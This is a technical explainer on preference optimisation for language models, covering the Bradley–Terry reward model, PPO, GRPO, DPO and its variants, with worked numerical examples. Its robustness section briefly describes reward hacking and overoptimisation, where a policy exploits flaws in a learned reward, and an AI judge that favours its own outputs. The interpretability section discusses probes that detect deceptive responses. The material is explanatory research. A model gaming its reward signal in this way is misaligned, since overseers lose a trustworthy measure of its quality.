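# Preference optimisation with AI feedback, DPO and PPO: robustness, scaling and the use of interpretability signals

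## What preference optimisation is and what is being compared

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. When the judgements come from people, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When they come from another AI model, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Two training algorithms are widely used. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model writes responses and training reinforces those that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model on a stored set of comparisons. RLAIF refers to the source of the judgements, while PPO and DPO are ways of using them, so the three are not direct alternatives, although people often compare them as if they were.

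### From pretrained model to assistant

A pretrained language model has learnt to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Given a question, it continues the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model began with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that has been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, and stopped.

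The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect good answers to sample prompts and train the model to reproduce them, with the same next-token objective as before. This teaches the question-and-answer format, but good answers are expensive to write, and for tone, tact or the right amount of caution there is no single correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The whole approach relies on this. A comparison also provides information about what to avoid, which a good example does not.

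In the next stage, developers collect preference pairs, each made of two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. They fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, to those pairs, then train the language model to write responses that score well. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built with about 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model. For each reward-model prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model supplied the scores. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original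 GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots, fitted a reward function to their answers, and trained agents on it. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and InstructGPT and ChatGPT then made it famous.

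### The reward model and the Bradley–Terry assumption

A reward model takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns one number, r(x, y). Ouyang and colleagues made theirs out of the fine-tuned language model itself: they removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next token, and had the network output a score instead. Fitting such a model to comparisons requires some assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

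P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, training minimises the average of

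−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all pairs, which amounts to looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. DPO uses this property. The formula also treats all judges as if they shared a single set of preferences. Liu and colleagues describe variants that give each annotator a reliability parameter, and others that fit separate rewards to different people, but the plain version remains the default.

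Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge picks the lower-scored option falls towards zero as the gap between the scores widens. But real people sometimes misclick even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap. Without such a cap, a mislabelled pair with an obvious winner keeps pulling the scores in the wrong direction at nearly full strength.

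The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had seen with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers they had not seen with 69.6%. A reward model's accuracy could exceed the agreement rate. If all pairs were equally hard and labellers erred independently, 73% agreement would mean that each labeller picks the majority's answer about 84% of the time, so a model that always predicted the majority's answer would be about 84% accurate. The true ceiling depends on how much of the disagreement is error and how much is a real difference in taste, which we can't tell from the agreement rate alone.

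### The shared objective

The language model in training is called the policy, written π: for each prompt it is a probability distribution over responses. The last stage looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where the expectation E runs over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy itself writes, and the second term is likewise an average over the prompts. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's responses of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which measures how far the policy has moved. A response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference model contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to that average. The number β sets the price: a large β keeps the policy near its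 starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for keeping the policy close to the model it started from. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without this constraint the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. I think the first reason is stronger.

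The first matters more. Liu and colleagues describe a learned score as true quality plus some error, so optimising for high scores will also find responses that the reward model overrates. A reward model can therefore be right on average over its training pairs and badly wrong on the responses that optimisation finds.

PPO optimises this objective by sampling responses from the policy, scoring them with the reward model, and making a limited update to the policy. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a classification loss on the preference pairs can target the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

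### Who judges, and how the model learns

Neither loss depends on who made the comparison, so labels from any source can be used with any optimiser. In Liu and colleagues' statistical terms, RLAIF replaces the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with the probability that an AI model does, and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | InstructGPT: contractors' rankings, a reward model, then PPO (Ouyang and colleagues) | Human preference pairs and a classification loss (Rafailov and colleagues) |
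| AI labels | An AI model's comparisons, a reward model, then PPO | AI-labelled pairs such as the UltraFeedback dataset, then DPO (Lambert) |

AI feedback can be used without reinforcement learning, although the "RL" in RLAIF suggests otherwise. Constitutional AI, the best-known early example, has a model compare responses using written principles, and labels of this kind can either train a reward model or be used directly in DPO. An experiment that compares "RLAIF" with "DPO on human data" may therefore change both the source of the labels and the optimiser, in which case its result can't be attributed to either one alone.

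The table also doesn't show where the responses came from. Training is on-policy when the current policy generates the responses, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as another model or an older version of the same one. PPO generates new responses during training. DPO in its basic form uses a fixed set of pairs, which becomes off-policy as the model changes, even if the model wrote every response itself. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the pairs were off-policy from the start. According to Lambert, the chosen responses came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Developers can also run DPO in rounds, with new responses each time, so it doesn't have to use a fixed set. A fair comparison of DPO and PPO therefore has to account for differences in where the responses came from.

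Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judge to check the response, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. Lambert dates the term to the work on Tülu 3 in autumn 2024. Such a check is usually less noisy than a preference, but it covers only what a program can verify, which excludes tone and tact.

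### Senses of robustness and scaling

Claims that one method is "more robust" than another are hard to compare, because the word covers several different properties.

One is tolerance of wrong labels, meaning how much worse the policy gets if the chosen and rejected responses are swapped in some share of the pairs. Random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs, but a judge that consistently favours longer answers teaches the policy to write longer answers, and more labels from the same judge don't help. Lambert reports that GPT-4 has this length bias as a judge and also favours its own outputs.

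Resistance to overoptimisation is different from robustness to label noise. Overoptimisation occurs when the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls, and it can happen even with noise-free labels if the reward model generalises badly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) had already examined both reward hacking, where an agent exploits flaws in the learned reward, and the effects of noise in human labels.

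Robustness can also mean good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow some instructions about code and some in languages other than English, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. This is encouraging evidence of generalisation to new prompts, but a method that generalises in this way may still perform poorly when trained on bad labels.

The last point of comparison is training stability, meaning whether a run converges without delicate tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues present stability as a main advantage of DPO, which does have fewer components. But Lambert recalls that the first influential DPO models appeared only months after the method, once developers had found that it needed a lower learning rate.

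"Scaling" also needs defining, since it can refer to the number of labels, the amount of compute or model size. The case for AI feedback is clearest for labels, because human preference data is expensive. Lambert puts serious budgets for it at $100,000 to $1 million, more than many open projects can afford. A developer can use extra compute for more updates or for sampling more responses. Lambert reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely with RLVR, used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Claims about model size should specify which model, since the policy, the reward model and the AI judge can each be scaled separately. The original DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they could not show how the method behaves at the size of GPT-3 or larger.

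### Terms from interpretability

People, AI judges and checking programs all assess a response from the outside. An assessment could also use the activations inside a model as it reads or writes the response. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token and passes on.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that detects a concept such as deception from those activations. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive responses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct activations by combining a few features from a large set. People can interpret many of these features by looking at the texts that activate them.

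Two rates describe how well a detector of this kind works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad responses that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good responses that it flags. The chance that a flagged response is bad also depends on how common bad responses are. If a probe with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% checks 1,000 responses, of which 50 are deceptive, it flags 40 deceptive responses and 95 honest ones. If its flags were used as preference labels, about 70% of the responses marked down would be honest.

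## How PPO, GRPO and DPO work

PPO, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, which is closely related to PPO) all aim to maximise the KL-penalised objective above. Plain gradient ascent is difficult here because the policy samples its tokens one at a time, and a reward model's score has no derivative through a random draw. PPO and GRPO get round this by trial and error, while DPO starts from an exact formula for the best policy.

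### PPO, one batch at a time

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) maps the terms of reinforcement learning onto text generation. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the choice of the next token, from a vocabulary that often exceeds 50,000 tokens.

Each batch begins with the policy generating responses to a set of prompts. The training code records the probability of every token in the responses, and the reward model gives each finished response one score. Reward models score text unpredictably when the length limit cuts it off mid-sentence. Lambert advises scoring only the responses that reach an end-of-text marker and penalising the others.

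The KL penalty comes next, token by token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and also introduced GRPO, writes out the standard form. Token t receives the reward

r_t = s_t − β log[π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and s_t is usually the reward model's score on the last token and zero on all the others. Take a response of three tokens with a score of 1.0, set β to 0.1, and suppose that the three log-ratios are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0. The rewards are then −0.05, 0.02 and 0.90. Adding up the rewards from each token to the end gives that token's return: 0.87, 0.92 and 0.90.

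A return of 0.87 could be good or bad, depending on how hard the prompt was. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model or critic, to predict the return from each partial response. A token's advantage is its return minus that prediction. If three tokens have returns of 0.87, 0.92 and 0.90, and the value model predicted 0.50, 0.60 and 0.95, their advantages are 0.37, 0.32 and −0.05. The update will make the first two tokens more probable and the third slightly less so, even though all three belong to the same well-scored response.

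Most implementations refine this method with generalised advantage estimation, which has a setting λ between 0 and 1. It reduces to the subtraction above at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it compares each prediction only with the token's own reward plus the next prediction. In the example, λ = 0 gives 0.05, 0.37 and −0.05. The second token gets nearly all the credit because the predicted return rose from 0.60 to 0.95 once the policy had written it. Low values of λ give less noisy estimates, but their accuracy depends on the value model. *DeepSeekMath* cautions that it may be hard to make a value model accurate at every token when only the last one gets a score. A common precaution, which Lambert traces to InstructGPT, is to start the value model from the reward model's weights.

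The last step changes the policy. Sampling is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch (one to four, according to Lambert), and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π_old is the policy as it stood when it wrote the batch. One could simply maximise the average of ρ_t A_t, where A_t is the advantage. That raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the rest, but nothing stops the ratio from running far away from 1 on the evidence of a single batch. PPO maximises the average of

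min[ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t]

where the clip function replaces a ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and one above 1 + ε with 1 + ε.

Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that a token's ratio has reached 1.5. If its advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which small changes in the ratio don't affect, so the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which does depend on the ratio, so the gradient is nonzero and the update lowers the token's probability. This asymmetry is deliberate, because it lets the update reverse the policy's drift towards a token that turned out badly.

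| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | pushes it down |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | pushes it up |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

The clip removes the incentive to move the ratio further in the same direction, but it doesn't pull the ratio back. All tokens share the same weights, so updates from other tokens can still push this token's ratio past 1.2.

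The clip and the KL penalty both keep the policy close to another policy. The clip limits how far the policy moves from π_old during one batch, and π_old changes with every batch, while the KL penalty limits the total drift from π_ref, which stays fixed. A run could therefore stay within the clip range at every step and still end up very far from the reference model after a thousand batches.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no clip and no penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because the policy finished far worse than random on one task. With the clip, the averages were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 for ε of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The best of several KL penalties between the old and new policies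 reached 0.74. These results are good evidence that some limit on policy changes is necessary, but weak evidence for 0.2 in particular, at least for language models, since the networks tested had two hidden layers of 64 units.

### GRPO: a group instead of a value model

GRPO drops the value model and estimates what was to be expected from a prompt by answering it several times. The policy writes G responses to one prompt, the reward model or checking program scores them, and response i gets the advantage

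A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take four answers to a mathematics problem, of which the first and last are correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Those figures use the formula that divides by the number of responses. The other common formula divides by one fewer and gives about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on alternatives to the clipped objective, points out that the estimate depends on this convention, and that the code needs a small constant in the denominator for groups with no spread. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

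The advantages then go into the same clipped objective as in PPO:

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min[ρ_i,t A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β D_i,t }

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. The KL penalty moves from the reward into the objective, as the per-token term D = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1. This estimate is never negative. If the policy makes a token twice as probable as it was under the reference model, D is about 0.19, and if it makes the token half as probable, D is about 0.31. The plain log-ratio would be +0.69 and −0.69. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and 64 responses per question. Lambert reports that many developers who train on verifiable rewards now omit the KL term.

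*DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch. The current and old policies are identical when that update is computed, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping matters only when developers reuse samples for further updates.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a muddled step in a solution that happens to reach the right answer gets as much reinforcement as the good steps. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it.

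Dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving relatively more influence to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If one of eight responses is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. The absolute values add up to 5.3, compared with 8 for a prompt with four right and four wrong. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4. A variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division for this reason. Lambert is not sure that this is an improvement, because a single success on a hard problem may be what the policy should learn from.

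The factor 1/|y_i| is also contentious. It spreads a wrong answer's penalty over its tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer is penalised a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token one. This favours long wrong answers over short ones. *OR Else* credits Dr. GRPO with identifying a bias of this kind towards longer responses and proposing an objective that corrects it.

### REINFORCE and the newer relatives

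REINFORCE, the older method behind all of these, multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by the response's reward minus a baseline, with no ratio or clip. Its leave-one-out version, RLOO, uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. For the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, this gives advantages of ±0.67, which are Dr. GRPO's ±0.5 multiplied by G/(G − 1).

Recent successors to GRPO mainly change how the probability ratio is clipped. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and clips that. CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation) caps the ratio and uses it as a fixed weight on the gradient, so no token drops out of the update. *OR Else* keeps GRPO's advantages but replaces the clipped objective with a differentiable one.

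CISPO comes from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax. It addresses a weakness of the clip, which leaves improbable tokens little room to become more likely. With a ratio limit of 1.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. MiniMax's developers found that words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of course in the reasoning, were rare in the base model's output. Their ratios rose sharply after the first update, and the clip then excluded them from later updates on the same batch. Because the developers made 16 rounds of updates on each batch, they lost most of the signal from those tokens. In their test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO, a GRPO variant with a higher upper limit on the ratio, in half the training steps on a set of competition mathematics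 problems. This is a single comparison on one benchmark by the method's inventors, and the clipping problem should be much smaller with only one or two steps per batch.

*MiniMax-M1* also reports a numerical failure. The ratio only makes sense if the program that generates text and the program that trains the model compute the same probabilities for the same weights. For MiniMax's model they didn't, because of rounding in the output layer. The reward stopped growing, which a developer could easily have blamed on the algorithm. Raising the numerical precision in that layer fixed the problem.

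### DPO: the derivation

The objective has an exact solution. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where the normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove this by rearranging the objective. For a single prompt it equals

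β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

and the policy π appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best available choice is π = π*.

In a small example, a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to a Z of 2.793. Dividing by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities, which are about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The best response is now the most likely, but the worst still appears almost a fifth of the time. This policy scores 1.03 on the objective, compared with 0.70 for the reference model. Always giving the third response scores only 0.39, because the KL penalty of 1.61 cancels most of its reward of 2. The optimal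 policy would choose the third response more than 99.9% of the time if β were 0.1, and would barely differ from the reference model if β were 10.

For a real language model nobody can compute π* this way, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. DPO avoids the sum by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

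r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

In the example, the log-ratios of the three responses are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and log Z is 1.03. Adding log Z to each log-ratio gives back the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Because log Z is the same for every response to the prompt, the differences between the log-ratios equal the differences between the rewards.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. Substituting the expression above for both responses in a pair, the term β log Z(x) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

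P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( β log[π*(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π*(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Every quantity on the right is now something a language model can compute by reading the two responses. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π* and looks for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. The loss is the average over all pairs of

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

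This is the ordinary loss for fitting a reward model, with β times the log-ratio as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. They prove that any reward function can be brought into this form by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Adding this amount changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Whether training on a finite set of pairs reaches the same policy as RLHF depends on further conditions. The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two responses.

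### One pair through the DPO loss

Suppose β is 0.1, the default in the original experiments, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected response by 3. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. This margin implies a 62% chance that a judge prefers the chosen response, so the loss is −log 0.62, about 0.474. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693.

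The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−margin) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

so a descent step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less, with a strength that depends on σ(−margin). For a margin of 0.5 this weight is about 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start. If the same pair carried the opposite label, the margin would be −0.5 and the weight 0.62. DPO thus works hardest on the pairs that the policy currently gets wrong and gradually loses interest in the others. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The drawback is that a mislabelled pair also looks like one that the policy gets wrong.

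When β is small, the weight falls very slowly as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. For the weight to fall to 0.05, the margin has to reach about 2.9, which at a β of 0.1 means a gap of 29. That is less extreme when spread over a few hundred tokens, but it is still much larger than the gap of 5 in the example.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 as +2 and −3, but with −1 and −6 the policy has become less likely to write either response, including the one the judge preferred. The lost probability has gone to other responses, and the pair contains no information about those.

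### SimPO, KTO and ORPO

The DPO loss has many variations. Some change only its shape: IPO, for example, uses a squared error. SimPO, KTO and ORPO also change what training needs as input.

SimPO removes the reference model. As the implicit reward it uses the average log-probability per token, and it also asks the chosen response to win by a margin γ. The loss for a pair is

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

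According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the reason for the change is that DPO's ranking of two responses often disagrees with their probabilities during generation. For the pair in the previous example, suppose that both responses have 50 tokens, that the chosen one has a log-probability of −50 (up from −52 under the reference model) and that the rejected one has −43 (down from −40). DPO gives a loss of 0.474 and treats the pair as more or less correctly ordered, even though the policy is still about 1,100 times more likely to generate the rejected response. SimPO compares the log-probabilities per token, −1.00 for the chosen response and −0.86 for the rejected one, and treats the pair as wrongly ordered. With β at 10 and γ at 1, its loss is about 2.49.

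The loss divides by length because log-probabilities add up over tokens. *MDPO* (2025), which builds on SimPO for mathematical reasoning, describes this division as a guard against long answers of lower quality. *SimPO* (2024) claims consistent gains over earlier methods, and found that a β as large as 10 worked better in some settings, so its β is on a different scale from DPO's. In DPO, the reference model is what remains of the KL penalty. SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in the loss itself holds the policy near its starting point, and the developer has to rely on a low learning rate and a short run.

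KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) removes the pairs. Each training example is a single response with a label, desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user. The loss, in the notation of *MR-Align* (2025), is the average over all examples of

λ_y − v(x, y)

where λ_y is a positive weight that can differ between the two labels. Write h for the log-ratio log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. For a desirable response v is λ_y σ(β(h − z)), and for an undesirable one it is λ_y σ(β(z − h)). The number z is a reference point, an estimate of the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model. The idea comes from prospect theory in economics, which, as *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) summarises it, holds that people value an outcome relative to some reference point, such as their current wealth. With β at 0.1, both weights at 1 and z at 1, a desirable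 response with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.475, and an undesirable one with −3 has a loss of 0.401.

KTO also differs from DPO in how it weights labels that the policy disagrees with. In DPO, the weight on a pair climbs towards 1 as the disagreement grows. In KTO, v is steepest near the reference point and flattens out on both sides. At a margin of −5, DPO's weight is 0.99, while the corresponding factor in KTO is below 0.01. A label that strongly contradicts the policy therefore has almost no effect on the KTO update, which limits the damage from wrong labels but makes it harder to correct a policy that is wrong. *KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of pairwise methods, but concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

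ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) removes the separate fine-tuning stage. It adds a preference term to the supervised loss, so that one run teaches the model to reproduce the chosen responses and to avoid the rejected ones, again with no reference model. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares many of these losses, gives the version for one pair as

−log p(y⁺|x) − λ log σ( log[p(y⁺|x) / (1 − p(y⁺|x))] − log[p(y⁻|x) / (1 − p(y⁻|x))] )

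Here p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and λ now sets the weight of the preference term. The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, which directly counters the DPO failure in which both responses become less probable. The second term compares odds, p/(1 − p), rather than probabilities. *ORPO* (2024) argues that comparing probabilities would suppress the rejected response too strongly in a model that hasn't yet adapted to the task. If p is 0.4 for the chosen response, a gap of 2 in log-probability requires p for the rejected response to fall to 0.054, whereas a gap of 2 in log-odds requires it to fall only to 0.083.

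### Online and iterative DPO

Once a fixed set of preference pairs has become off-policy, the policy may rarely generate responses like the stored ones. Raising or lowering the probabilities of the stored responses then has only an indirect effect on what the policy generates.

Online DPO collects new preference pairs during training. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version called OAIF (online AI feedback). At each training step, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a language model acting as annotator picks the better one, and a gradient step on the usual DPO loss for that pair updates the policy. The pair is then discarded, and the next step starts with new responses. The loss treats the two responses as fixed, so no gradient has to pass through the sampling. A squared or hinge-shaped loss can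 replace the DPO loss in the same loop.

The annotator has to label responses as fast as training produces them, which in practice rules out people, so this method tends to be used with AI feedback. Iterative DPO is a compromise in which the policy writes a large set of responses, annotators of any kind label them, DPO trains on the pairs for a while, and the cycle repeats a few times. Within a round, the policy gradually moves away from the version that wrote the responses, but never by more than one round of training.

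Online DPO, which samples its preference pairs from the current policy, differs much less from PPO because both methods learn from the policy's own responses. PPO still uses numerical scores and can assign credit to individual tokens, while online DPO learns only which of two whole responses was preferred.

*DeepSeekMath* has some indirect evidence on why fresh samples help. The paper reports fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on only its correct solutions to mathematics problems, sampled either from the starting model or, in the online version, from the current model. The two versions did about equally well early in training, when they were sampling from nearly the same distribution, but the online version did clearly better later. This was filtered fine-tuning, not DPO, but the explanation doesn't depend on the loss.

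When training runs in rounds, a developer can keep the original reference model throughout or replace it with the latest policy at the start of each round, as *DeepSeekMath* did in its iterative version of GRPO. Replacing it weakens the KL penalty. If the reward function stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so k rounds with a given β end at the same policy as a single round with β/k. In the example with three responses, a second round would move the probabilities from 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 to about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, the same result as a single round with a β of 0.5. Two runs that report the same β can therefore differ greatly in how tightly the penalty held them to the original model.

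## What theory says about when DPO and reward-based training agree

The derivation of DPO links every reward function to its optimal policy. However, a training run has a limited number of preference pairs, limited network capacity and a limited number of steps, so DPO may reach a different policy from the one RLHF would have found with the same data.

### Conditions for a shared optimum

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods have the same optimum under three conditions:

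- The reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions. In symbols, R = R(Π), where R is the set of functions that the reward model can compute, and R(Π) is the set of functions log π(y|x) for all policies π in the class Π.
- The class Π contains the policies that solve the two problems.
- Both methods optimise exactly.

The proof holds for any amount of data, even if the preference model is wrong. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of rewards reproduces this cycle, and the closest Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. Both methods then keep the reference model's relative probabilities for the three, so they agree even though neither has learnt the cycle.

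Developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same network. But the reward model gives one score to a whole response, while DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the rewards the reward model can represent (R) needn't match those the policy can represent (R(Π)). *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that the better method depends on which of the two models is misspecified, meaning that the reward model can't represent the true reward or the policy can't represent the optimal policy.

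If Π doesn't contain the optimum, both methods can only approximate it. DPO fits the stored pairs as closely as it can, so the most common pairs have the most influence, while RLHF maximises the average reward of the policy's own responses, which gives more weight to those it generates more often. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses this case for policies with a limited set of parameters. Its approximations become accurate when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model.

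### When the reference model prefers the wrong response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation hides a further assumption, namely that the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Write δ for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and Δr for the true reward gap. The optimal policy has

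δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β

so the assumption holds only if δ_ref > −Δr/β for every pair. The reference model may favour the rejected response, but not by more than the reward can make up at the given β.

With a β of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference, the reward adds 10 to δ. If δ is −12 under the reference model, it is −2 under the optimal policy, which is still about seven times more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one.

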